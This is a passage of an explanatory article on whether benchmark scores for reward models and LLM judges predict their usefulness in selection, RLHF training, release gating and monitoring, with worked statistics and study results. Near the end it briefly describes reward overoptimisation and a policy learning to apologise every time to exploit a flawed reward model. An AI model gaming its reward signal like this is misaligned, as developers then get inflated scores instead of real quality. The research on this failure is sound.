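# How well benchmarks for reward models and LLM judges predict performance in production

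## What do judge benchmarks test, and what are judges used for in production?

Reward models and LLM judges are AI systems that assess the output of other AI systems. A reward model reads a prompt and a response and returns a number that rates the response. An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model that reads a response and marking instructions, then writes a verdict. Developers use both because human assessment is slow and expensive, and because much of what a chatbot writes can't be checked against an answer key. Researchers compare both on benchmarks, which are test sets of responses with known verdicts. Companies often start from benchmark scores when choosing a judge for their own products. Whether a score is a good guide depends on what the benchmark measures and what the product needs from the judge.

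### How reward models and LLM judges work

A reward model begins with preference data. People, or sometimes another model, look at two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, which becomes the "chosen" response and leaves the other as the "rejected" one. Developers then take a copy of a language model, swap the layer that predicts the next word for one that outputs a single number, and train it until chosen responses tend to score above rejected ones. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, give the standard link between scores and preferences, a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons:

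$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two responses, and r is the score. If the model scores the first response 3 and the second 2, the formula implies a 73% chance that a labeller would prefer the first, since e³ / (e³ + e²) ≈ 20.1 / 27.5 ≈ 0.73. Scores of 10 and 9 give the same probability, because it depends only on the difference between the scores. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training minimises the penalty log(1 + e^(rejected score − chosen score)), which is about 0.31 when the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower.

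Training compares only responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't give scores a common zero point across prompts. If an answer to a tax question scores 3 and a poem scores 2, the tax answer isn't necessarily better.

An LLM judge needs no special training, though some developers fine-tune one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways to prompt a judge. In pairwise judging, the judge picks the better of two answers or declares a tie. In pointwise judging, which the paper calls single answer grading, it scores one answer alone. The third way adds a reference solution to either of these, which helps with mathematics. Pairwise judging needs many more comparisons as the number of systems grows, from 15 pairs for six systems to 190 for twenty, while pointwise scores can miss small differences between answers. Pairwise judges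 also show position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. On pairs of deliberately similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time. The usual remedy is to run each comparison twice with the order swapped.

The marking instructions are often a rubric. *Eval-driven development*, by Girme, Miller and colleagues, gives a simplified example from the travel company Airbnb, in which a judge grades the readability of short explanations of property listings. The judge returns 1 if the text reads cleanly and 0 if it has a salesy tone, internal jargon, a missing article or an exclamation mark. It must also give its reasons, unlike a reward model, which returns only a number.

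### One benchmark item, taken apart

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) shows a typical item from its mathematics set. The prompt asks what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The chosen response works through the angles and correctly answers that the triangle is acute and scalene. The three rejected responses all treat 80° as more than 90° and answer "obtuse".

The reference label, the verdict that counts as correct, is the one right response among the four. Malik and colleagues used a majority vote over model answers to find prompts with one correct and three incorrect responses, then checked every mathematics item by hand.

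A reward model scores the four responses separately and gets the item right only if the correct response scores highest. For example, it gets the item right if it gives the correct response 2.1 and the others 1.9, 1.4 and 0.3. If it gives one of the wrong responses 2.2 instead, it gets the item wrong, even though the correct response still scores higher than the other two.

A model that assigned scores at random would rank the correct response first among the four 25% of the time, compared with 50% on the original RewardBench, which has one chosen and one rejected response per prompt. Having more responses can also lower the scores of good judges. If a judge were right on 90% of two-way comparisons and its errors were independent, it would rank the correct response above all three wrong ones only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of the time. A fall from 90% on a two-candidate benchmark to 73% on a four-candidate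 one may therefore reflect the format alone.

### Four benchmarks

**MT-Bench** (2023) has 80 two-turn questions that Zheng and colleagues wrote, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, coding and mathematics. Six models answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. A judge's verdict counts as correct when it matches a human vote.

**RewardBench** (2024) contains 2,985 prompts in its four main sections, most of them from existing test sets. Lambert and colleagues paired responses so that one was better for a reason a person could verify: working code against the same code with a bug, a refusal against dangerous instructions, or a strong model's answer against a weak one's. A reward model gets a pair right when it scores the better response higher.

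**JudgeBench** (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) covers harder questions. Its exam, reasoning, mathematics and programming problems come from existing test sets. GPT-4o answered each problem several times, and the team kept the problems where it gave both right and wrong answers, which produced 350 pairs of right and wrong answers. A program and then GPT-4o-mini checked whether each response was correct, and the team dropped responses where the two checks disagreed.

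**RewardBench 2** (2025) has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real chatbot users. Labelling varies by subject. Two language models had to agree on factual accuracy, programs checked whether responses followed formatting instructions, and people checked the mathematics and safety items. Most items have one acceptable response among four, but some have several, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". For these, every valid answer should score higher than every invalid one.

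"Correct" therefore means different things on these four benchmarks. On MT-Bench, the correct choice is the response a person preferred. On JudgeBench, a response with a wrong final answer loses even if every reader would prefer it. A consistent judge can therefore do well on one and badly on the other. All four benchmarks consist mainly of fairly short answers, and apart from MT-Bench's second turns, they mostly concern a single request.

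JudgeBench presents each pair to an LLM judge in both orders and counts contradictory verdicts as wrong. A judge that always picked the first response would therefore score zero, and one that guessed at random each time would score 25%, well below the 50% that Tan and colleagues use as the random baseline. PandaLM, an early fine-tuned judge, scored 13%. Reward models score each response separately, so order doesn't affect them, and comparing them with LLM judges on this benchmark partly measures position bias.

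### Accuracy, kappa, sensitivity and specificity

Benchmarks usually report accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the reference label. The label may be a preference between two responses or a right-or-wrong mark on one; *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) uses accuracy for both. Other measures become necessary when one verdict is much commoner than the other. Suppose an expert and a judge each sort the same 100 chatbot answers into faulty and acceptable:

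| | Judge: faulty | Judge: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: faulty | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Expert: acceptable | 6 | 84 | 90 |

The two agree on 4 + 84 answers, an accuracy of 88%. But each calls 90% of answers acceptable, and two raters who did that at random would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of answers. Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement from the actual agreement and divides the result by the largest possible improvement over chance, which gives (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

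Sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases that the judge marks positive. If "positive" means faulty, this judge's sensitivity is 40%, because it flagged 4 of the 10 faulty answers. Specificity is the share of truly negative cases that the judge marks negative, here 84 of 90, or 93%. A judge that passed every answer would be more accurate, at 90%, but its kappa and sensitivity would both be zero.

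Judges that give graded scores need to be tested on how far their scores are from human ones. *How we optimized Dash's relevance judge with DSPy* (Wang and Meyerzon, 2026), from Dropbox, compares a judge's 1-to-5 ratings with human ratings by squared error, so a 4 in place of a 5 is an error of 1 and a 1 in place of a 5 is an error of 16. It also counts a response as fully wrong if software cannot read it. With the original prompt, the small model gemma-3-12b returned unreadable output for 358 of 856 ratings.

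### Four uses, and what each one needs

*A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale* (Kulkarni, Bhatawdekar and Garcia, 2025) describes how Dropbox uses LLM judges to evaluate Dash, a product that searches a company's files and messages and answers questions about them. The judge receives the query, the answer, the source documents where available and sometimes a hidden reference answer. It returns separate scores for qualities such as factual accuracy, citations and clarity, with an explanation. When an engineer proposes a change, about 150 fixed queries run automatically and the scores come back in under ten minutes. Before release, a larger and more varied set runs with stricter thresholds. After release, the same scoring logic runs on a sample of live traffic. Engineers also review 5–10% of the test suite by hand for each release.

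That pipeline covers gating and monitoring. Elsewhere Dropbox uses judges for training. The remaining use, selection, is easier to see in software engineering.

**Selecting among responses.** In best-of-n selection, a system samples n responses to one prompt and keeps the one the judge scores highest. A coding system from Stanford Scaling Intelligence works similarly. It generates ten candidate edits for each software problem, uses model-written tests to narrow them to three, and has a model choose among those. If three of the ten edits work, a random pick succeeds 30% of the time and a perfect judge succeeds every time, but no judge can help if none of them work. The judge only has to rank a working edit first, so the order of the failures doesn't matter. It also doesn't matter that reward scores have no common zero point across prompts, because the judge only compares responses to the same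 prompt. However, the candidates usually come from one model and may differ far less than the strong and weak answers that some benchmarks pair up.

**Training a model.** In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the policy (the model under training) writes responses, a reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy towards higher scores. The reward model must correctly judge differences in quality among the policy's own responses, and keep doing so as training changes those responses, while a benchmark's responses stay fixed. Results in selection and training are therefore separate from accuracy on a benchmark, and Malik and colleagues tested how closely benchmark scores track them.

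Judges can also supply training labels. *Using LLMs to amplify human labeling and improve Dash search relevance* (Meyerzon, 2026) describes how Dropbox checks an LLM judge against a small human-labelled set, then has it rate hundreds of thousands or even millions of search results. Dropbox uses these ratings to train a faster ranking model, because the LLM would be too slow to rank results while a user waits. Random errors in so many labels partly cancel out, but the ranking model learns consistent errors, such as overrating old documents. Dropbox also uses judges to optimise prompts. *How we used DSPy to turn AI evaluations into better responses* (Jumani and Meyerzon, 2026) describes an algorithm that rewrites the chat agent's instructions, replays past conversations and uses the judge's scores to guide the next rewrite. This requires much the same of the judge as training does, although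 the agent's weights don't change.

**To gate a release**, a team scores the current version and a proposed one on an offline evaluation suite (a fixed set of tasks) and blocks the change if quality falls. The judge must get the difference between two averages right, or which side of a threshold an average is on. Mistakes on individual answers matter less if the judge makes them at the same rates for both versions. Suppose a judge passes 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. If the old version is good 80% of the time and the new one 84%, the judge reports pass rates of 76.0% and 78.8%. The reported gap is 2.8 points instead of 4, but the new version still scores higher. If the judge overrates the new version's writing style, it could exaggerate the gap or report one that doesn't exist.

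*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) measured how well current models match human voters on both individual verdicts and rankings. Five judges compared responses from nine chatbots in 4,000 contests that users of the public site Chatbot Arena had already voted on. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed only weakly with individual votes, with a kappa of 0.27, yet it put 34 of the 36 possible pairs of chatbots in the same order as the voters did. GPT-6 Luna had a kappa of 0.05 and matched 21 of 36, barely more than half. Agreement was low partly because each label was one user's vote and the judges could return ties, while the sample contained no tied votes. Even so, low agreement on individual votes accompanied a nearly correct ranking in one case and a nearly random one in the other. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 matched 30 of 36 pairs, fewer than Haiku. Han and Kim point out that these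 results measure closeness to Arena voters' tastes, and a team gating on factual accuracy would need a different reference.

**Monitoring live traffic.** A monitor labels real conversations or logs to find faults. Dropbox tracks scores over one-hour, six-hour and 24-hour windows and alerts engineers when they drift past a threshold. A worked example from Girme and colleagues samples 5% of traffic each day and sends flagged answers to people. To find individual faults, the judge needs high sensitivity, so that it misses few, and high specificity, so that reviewers don't get too many false alarms when most answers are fine. To track a fault rate over time, its error rates must also stay steady as users and topics change. Accuracy on a set of matched pairs doesn't show that a judge meets either requirement. Every pair contains a better response, whereas a monitor usually gets one answer at a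 time and has to decide whether anything is wrong with it.

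## Does a high score carry over to other benchmarks and to newer models' answers?

Moving a judge from one benchmark to another changes much less than moving it into a product. The answers are still short, the labels are still known, and the judge does much the same job. If a high score on one benchmark doesn't carry over to another, it is weak evidence of how the judge will perform in a product, where the questions, the answers and the job may all differ.

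### The same 21 judges on three benchmarks

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 LLM judges from nine providers on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench. They collected about 541,000 judgments in March and April 2026, using one set of pairwise instructions throughout, and ranked the judges on each benchmark by Cohen's kappa. Seven of the judges show how far the ranks moved:

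| Judge (release) | MT-Bench rank (kappa) | JudgeBench rank (kappa) | RewardBench rank (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 1 (0.511) | 2 (0.841) | 1 (0.898) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 2 (0.489) | 1 (0.875) | 4 (0.879) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (December 2025) | 3 (0.486) | 13 (0.545) | 12 (0.826) |
| Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) | 5 (0.465) | 20 (0.283) | 17 (0.769) |
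| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 8 (0.451) | 18 (0.309) | 18 (0.745) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) | 15 (0.435) | 7 (0.653) | 6 (0.873) |
| Minimax M2.7 (March 2026) | 17 (0.430) | 5 (0.715) | 10 (0.834) |

Llama 3.3 70B placed fifth on MT-Bench but was one of the worst judges on JudgeBench. It matched 66% of the JudgeBench labels. Each judge saw each pair once, and random guessing would have matched 50%.

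Scores did carry over well between JudgeBench and RewardBench, whose labels mostly rest on checkable faults, but poorly between either of them and MT-Bench, whose labels are human preferences. Across the full set of ranks, the rank correlation between JudgeBench and RewardBench is 0.89, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. The correlation between MT-Bench and either of the others is only about 0.5.

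MT-Bench also separates these judges very little. All 21 kappas fall between 0.376 and 0.511, compared with 0.616 to 0.898 on RewardBench and 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench. The 5th and 15th judges on MT-Bench differ by only 0.03, about the margin of error on a single kappa from 2,391 comparisons. The true margin is probably wider, because those comparisons cover only 80 questions. A different set of questions could change much of the order in the middle of the table. Llama's drop on JudgeBench is too large to explain that way, although its exact place among the bottom few is uncertain.

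Judges have improved more than the narrow range of MT-Bench kappas suggests. OpenAI released GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 over nearly two years, and their kappas barely change on MT-Bench (0.451, 0.451 and 0.457) but rise on JudgeBench from 0.309 to 0.487 to 0.606.

The strongest judges now score close to the maximum on JudgeBench as well. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 96.4% of its labels and Claude Opus 4.6 matched 95.6%. Those figures probably leave out a few verdicts. With labels split evenly between two answers, a 96.4% match should give a kappa of 0.93, but Gemini's is 0.84. If the match figures exclude cases where the judge declared a tie, and kappa counts them as errors, Gemini was right on about 92% of all pairs and Claude on about 94%. Either way, JudgeBench can no longer separate the strongest judges well, and stronger models have appeared since.

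Norman and colleagues also switched off or limited the reasoning that several of these models normally do before they answer. This can change scores a great deal on hard problems. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists JudgeBench scores for OpenAI's o3-mini of 75% at low reasoning effort and 86% at high effort. A judge's leaderboard score may therefore not apply when a team runs it at a different setting.

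### Judges that repeat the same mistake

A judge can give the same verdict every time and still be unreliable. Norman and colleagues gave 17 of the judges the same pairs three to five times and measured how well the repeated verdicts agreed, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. They ran every judge at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, so high repeatability is expected. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 on MT-Bench, the highest of all, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988.

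Qwen and Gemini 2.5 Flash also had the worst position bias of the 21 judges. The study showed each pair in both orders, so a judge with no position bias should choose the first response half the time. Qwen's rate was 19 percentage points away from half, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 12.5 points away. Rerunning either judge with the responses in the same order would give the same biased verdict, and only swapping the order would reveal the bias.

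A judge's swap-test result on one benchmark may not carry over to another. Across the 17 judges, reversing the order of the answers changed an average of 10% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. The rate rose from 8% to 25% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 13% to 38% for GPT-4o-mini, but fell from about 4% to 2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A plausible reason is that a judge falls back on position when it can't tell which answer is right, in which case the rate depends on how hard the pairs are for that judge.

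The study also reports almost no correlation between a response's extra length and the judge's verdict, at most 0.01 for any judge. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because a longer answer is sometimes better, and a good judge should then prefer it.

### Does raw agreement overstate skill by 40 points?

Norman and colleagues claim that raw agreement on MT-Bench overstates a judge's skill by 34 to 41 points. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched 85% of human verdicts but had a kappa of 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they take to be about one third because MT-Bench allows ties as a third verdict.

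That explanation doesn't account for a kappa of 0.48. If chance agreement were one third, a judge with 85% agreement would have a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.78. With two equally common verdicts, chance agreement is 50% and the kappa would be (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

Ties account for most of the difference. The 85% excludes comparisons that the human called a tie, while kappa includes them. Suppose people cast 100 votes: 40 for the first response, 40 for the second and 20 ties. A judge picks each response equally often, never declares a tie, and matches 85% of the 80 decided votes, so it agrees with 68 of the 100. By chance it would agree with 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 40 = 40. Its kappa is (0.68 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.47, almost exactly what the study found for judges at this level.

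Both assumptions are realistic. The agreement figures in Zheng and colleagues imply that MT-Bench's human raters declared ties in about a fifth of comparisons. LLM judges declare ties much less often. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 did so in only 4.25% of single-turn comparisons.

The other two benchmarks provide a check, because their labels contain no ties. When two verdicts are equally common, the gap between raw agreement and kappa should equal the judge's error rate. A judge with 90% agreement has a kappa of 0.80, for instance, a gap of 10 points. Applied to the average judge in the study, the rule gives:

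| Benchmark | Ties in human labels? | Average raw agreement | Gap expected from chance | Gap reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Yes | 83% | 17 points | 39 points |
| JudgeBench | No | 79% | 21 points | 24 points |
| RewardBench | No | 91% | 9 points | 10 points |

Chance explains nearly all of the gap on JudgeBench and RewardBench but less than half on MT-Bench. The other 22 points on MT-Bench come mainly from measuring kappa on a different set of comparisons.

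Missed ties do no harm when a system is choosing one response to show a user, since either of two equally good responses will do. But a judge that almost never outputs a tie can mislead a team that wants to know whether a new version of its product is better than the old one, particularly if an irrelevant factor such as position bias decides the close cases.

### How far human disagreement caps the score

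No judge could match every human vote on MT-Bench, because the voters disagree with each other. In Zheng and colleagues' study, when neither person called a tie, two human raters picked the same response 81% of the time on first turns and 82% on second turns. GPT-4 matched human votes more often, 85% of the time on both turns.

A judge can match human votes more often than two raters match each other, because it can side with the majority, while an individual rater sometimes doesn't. Suppose each rater picks the more popular response with probability q. Two raters then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 0.81 when q is about 0.89. A judge that always picked the more popular response would match 89% of votes. That is the most favourable case, because it assumes disagreement is spread evenly over all the pairs. If people were unanimous on some pairs and split evenly on the rest,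 the best possible judge would match only 81%. The ceiling therefore lies between 81% and 89%. The best of the 21 judges in Norman and colleagues reached 85%, so a better judge may have almost nothing left to gain.

Kappas between human raters are also low. Counting ties, pairs of human raters agreed 63% of the time on first turns and 67% on second turns. Assuming the same 40, 40 and 20 split of votes as before, those rates give kappas of about 0.42 and 0.48. The judges' kappas of 0.38 to 0.51 are in the same range, so a judge with a kappa of 0.48 on this benchmark agrees with a person about as well as another person would.

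Many of the disagreements between human raters and GPT-4 seem to be matters of opinion. When a rater's choice differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the rater GPT-4's reasoning. Raters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%, though a confident explanation may have persuaded some of them regardless of its merit.

### Newer models' answers

MT-Bench's answers came from models ranging from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had no training as an assistant. Judging is easier when models differ this much. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people around 70% of the time when two models were closely matched and almost 100% of the time when one was far better. A judge that compares two recent versions of the same product will mostly be judging closely matched models.

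Later results are consistent with this. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, GPT-4.1 agreed with the human voter in 68% of the comparisons where both chose a winner (2,298 of 3,400). In 2023, GPT-4 had matched 87% of votes on Chatbot Arena, but that figure left out every comparison in which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped, which removed many of the hard cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a kappa of 0.44 on MT-Bench but only 0.27 on the more recent Arena votes that Han and Kim used. The voters and the treatment of ties differ between these studies, so closer competition probably explains only part of the drop in agreement.

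A further problem is that fine-tuned judges learn from the answers of particular models, which go out of date. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the resulting loss of accuracy. They sorted answer-writing models into an older, weaker group, which solved 17–26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems on a single try, and a newer, stronger group, which solved 42–50%. Each test pair contained one right and one wrong answer from the same model. They then trained three base models of 8 to 24 billion parameters as judges, using three methods: imitating good verdicts, learning to prefer good verdicts over bad ones, and both together. This produced nine judges trained on the weaker group's answers and nine trained on the stronger group's.

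Comparing these judges separates the effect of new answers from the effect of new questions:

| Comparison | Range (points of accuracy) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Judge trained on weaker answers: stronger answers instead of weaker ones | −6.2 to −0.9 | −3.6 |
| Stronger answers: judge trained on stronger answers instead of weaker ones | +0.3 to +7.6 | +4.1 |
| Weaker answers: judge trained on stronger answers instead of weaker ones | −3.3 to +2.1 | −1.1 |
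| Questions absent from training instead of questions seen in training | −10.2 to +0.6 | −4.9 |

All nine judges trained on weaker answers lost accuracy on stronger ones. Eight of the nine judges trained on stronger answers did better on those than on weaker ones, which suggests that the loss wasn't simply because stronger answers are harder to judge. Accuracy seems to depend on whether the answers resemble the ones in training. Retraining on newer answers helped every judge and only slightly reduced accuracy on the old ones.

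New questions lowered accuracy more than new answers did. In the last comparison, the answers were new to the judge in both cases, and only the questions differed. The largest base model, with 24 billion parameters, lost the most accuracy under every training method. The two effects also add up, so a judge trained on weaker answers was about 8 points less accurate on new questions with stronger answers than on its training questions with new answers from the weaker group. A developer who tests a judge on questions from its training set will miss most of that loss, even if the answers are new.

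Further training on stronger answers can sometimes update a judge well enough to avoid retraining it from scratch. Singh and colleagues tried this with three judges trained on weaker answers. Two scored within a point of a judge trained only on the stronger answers, and the third was 3.3 points behind.

The losses in production could be larger or smaller. The models that wrote the answers all came out between June 2024 and March 2025, while a judge used for two years would grade answers from models with a much wider range of release dates. These figures also cover only mathematics, though a second dataset of multiple-choice questions from 14 fields showed broadly similar patterns. The study doesn't cover general-purpose models that developers prompt to act as judges without further training. Those models have no fixed set of training answers that could become outdated in the same way.

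### Overfitting to the first RewardBench

A benchmark can also become less useful when developers optimize for it. Since RewardBench appeared in 2024, developers of reward models have been able to test each new model on it and keep whatever raised the score. Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 were less closely correlated for other developers' models than for models the team had trained itself. They suggest that some of the outside models had become tuned to the original RewardBench.

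The difference in correlation between Malik and colleagues' own models and outside models is weak evidence on its own. They report a correlation of 0.97 for 17 of their own models, but they deliberately trained three of those on reversed preferences, and these three score far below the rest. Any sensible benchmark would give them low scores, so including them raises the correlation. Without them it is about 0.90. Malik and colleagues give no figure for outside models, but the scores that Liu and colleagues list for 24 of them yield a correlation of 0.87, only slightly lower.

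Five of the 17 models score between 87% and 90% on RewardBench, and they score 66–73% on RewardBench 2. Three of the 24 outside models score in the same range on RewardBench but only 53–65% on RewardBench 2. The outside models' larger drop is consistent with overfitting to RewardBench, but differences in the underlying language models could also contribute, since some of the outside models have older or smaller ones.

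The gap is wider on benchmarks from other research groups. One of these, part of a collection called PPE, uses about 16,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena. Across the same 24 outside models, the correlation between RewardBench scores and agreement with these votes is about zero. One model, QRM-Gemma-2-27B, has a large effect on that result. It scores 94% on RewardBench and 77% on RewardBench 2 but matches only 52% of the human votes, barely better than guessing. Without it, the correlation is still only 0.17. Its good scores on both versions of RewardBench also suggest that the second isn't a fully independent check on the first.

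Some of the weakness comes from shared training data. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the 20 highest-ranked models on RewardBench used the same base model or very similar training data. Much of what they shared came from the Chinese company Skywork, whose 27-billion-parameter reward model scores 94% on RewardBench. On the hard pairs of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer is the more polished one, the same model scores 42%, worse than guessing. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) trained a different, smaller model on Skywork's preference data and got the same 42%. Developers who reuse a high-scoring model's training data can also reproduce its weakness, and they would not detect it with RewardBench.

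High scores can carry over from one benchmark to others. Liu and colleagues at Skywork later trained a new series of reward models on 26 million preference pairs, filtered with help from people and language models. Their main 8-billion-parameter model beat all 24 outside models on all seven benchmarks and scored 86.5% on RM-Bench's hard pairs. The developers ran these tests themselves, after removing training examples that overlapped with benchmark prompts. Their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored only 85% on RewardBench, below most of the outside models. Yet it matched more of the Chatbot Arena votes than any of them, so a team choosing a reward model by its RewardBench rank would have overlooked it.

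## Do reward model scores predict the results of selection and training?

A developer can use a reward model to improve a chatbot by picking the best of several responses or by training the chatbot to write responses that score higher. Benchmark scores have usually predicted the results of selection fairly well. They have been much worse at predicting the results of training, although they identify reward models too weak to use. In one set of experiments, the reward model with the highest benchmark score was the best of 17 at selection and the third worst at training.

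### How selection and training use the scores

Best-of-n selection keeps the highest-scoring of n responses without changing the model that writes them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback updates that model, called the policy, and the standard algorithm for doing so is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes PPO as moving the policy towards higher scores while limiting the size of each update. It also describes a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from a frozen copy of the starting policy.

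The updated policy then writes new responses, and the loop repeats. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the quantity that training tries to maximise as:

$$\text{average reward} - \lambda \cdot \mathrm{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{starting policy})$$

KL divergence measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from the starting policy's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

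A reward model only approximates what people want. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual pattern, called overoptimisation, in which the reward keeps rising while true quality rises for a while and then often falls. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton introduced a way to study this without paying people to rate every response. A large "gold" reward model stands in for human judgement, and smaller reward models learn from its preferences. Researchers can then train a policy on a small model's scores and check whether the gold score rises too.

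*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. This fault affects selection only when one of the n candidates happens to apologise, whereas during training the policy can learn to apologise every time.

### Three tests from 2024

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, trained a chatbot with each of nine reward models and asked people to vote on the results. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct first wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored them all. For each prompt, the team paired a reward model's top-scoring response with a lower-ranked one. They then trained a copy of that Llama model on each reward model's pairs using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no reward scores during training. Users of Chatbot Arena cast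 12,190 blind votes on the nine chatbots and a few unmodified Llama models.

The best of the nine chatbots reached an Arena score of 1216, compared with 1178 for the untrained model. Four of the nine scored between 1172 and 1176, so training brought them no measurable benefit. One of those four was trained with the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, which scores 94% on RewardBench, and another with the largest reward model in the test, which has 340 billion parameters. Across the nine, chatbots trained with reward models that scored higher on RewardBench tended to do worse.

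The negative correlation means that RewardBench was a poor guide for choosing among high-scoring reward models. Its scores may still help separate good reward models from bad ones. Frick and colleagues chose popular models that already scored well on RewardBench, and such a narrow range of scores would hide that difference.

The team's own benchmark, PPE, did better. Reward models' accuracy on PPE's human votes had a correlation of 0.77 with the final Arena results. But the team tested only nine reward models, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The team also chose this measure after comparing many, and the benchmark's votes came from the same website as the votes that produced the final results. A reward model's scores in its weakest categories predicted the results slightly better than its average did. Frick and colleagues suggest this is because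 a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area.

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark designed to resemble selection more closely. It covers 49 kinds of request, with responses from 14 language models and labels from GPT-4. It includes both ordinary pairs and lists in which the reward model must score one winner above every loser. On the helpfulness items, GPT-4o got 82% of pairs right but only 64% of lists.

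Models with similar accuracy on pairs can differ widely on lists. On the harmlessness items, Gemini 1.5 Pro got 66% of pairs right and the reward model InternLM2-20B got 67%, but Gemini got 30% of lists right and InternLM2 got 50%. Zhou and colleagues then used reward models for best-of-n selection on other test sets. Their benchmark predicted the results better than RewardBench did, and accuracy on its lists was a better predictor than accuracy on its pairs. They didn't test whether the scores predict the results of training.

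Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, compared selection and training in the same experiment. They trained ten reward models on one dataset, each with a different share of the labels flipped. Each model then took a turn as the "truth", with the other nine as imperfect copies, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, the team measured how much of the possible improvement a policy achieved when it used the copy instead of the truth:

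$$\text{share of improvement} = \frac{\text{true score using the copy} - \text{starting score}}{\text{true score using the truth} - \text{starting score}}$$

If the policy starts with a true score of 2 and reaches 6 using the truth but 5 using the copy, the share is 3/4. The remaining 1/4 is the paper's "policy regret".

The rank correlation between a copy's accuracy and the policy's results was 0.75 for best-of-n selection and 0.61 for PPO. Copies with similar accuracy could still produce quite different results. The gap between selection and PPO was wider within some subjects. For mathematics prompts alone, the correlation was 0.61 for selection but only 0.15 for PPO, possibly because PPO trains on all subjects together and they affect one another. Wen and colleagues ran PPO without the KL penalty, which may have made overoptimisation worse than in ordinary training.

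### RewardBench 2 in selection and in PPO

The most detailed comparison comes from Malik and colleagues, who developed RewardBench 2. To test selection, they had Tulu 3 8B SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, write 16 responses to each prompt from seven test sets covering mathematics, coding, reasoning, factual questions, instruction following and chat. They then calculated how well Tulu would have done if each of 113 reward models had picked its responses. The correlation between these results and the reward models' RewardBench 2 scores was 0.87. The benchmark's factuality section was the best single predictor.

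That figure probably overstates how well the benchmark would predict selection with a stronger chatbot. Malik and colleagues tried stronger chatbots, but too many of their 16 responses were correct for selection to make much difference. They chose a weaker one so that the responses would vary more in quality. The 113 reward models also varied widely in quality, which tends to raise a correlation.

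For training, the team ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting each run from the same Tulu model, which averaged 54.1 on nine test sets before training. The table shows the range of scores for each group of reward models. Selection and PPO used different test sets, so their scores are not comparable.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
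| Same lineage as the policy, matching training prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same lineage, different training prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Different lineage | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Same lineage, reversed preferences | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

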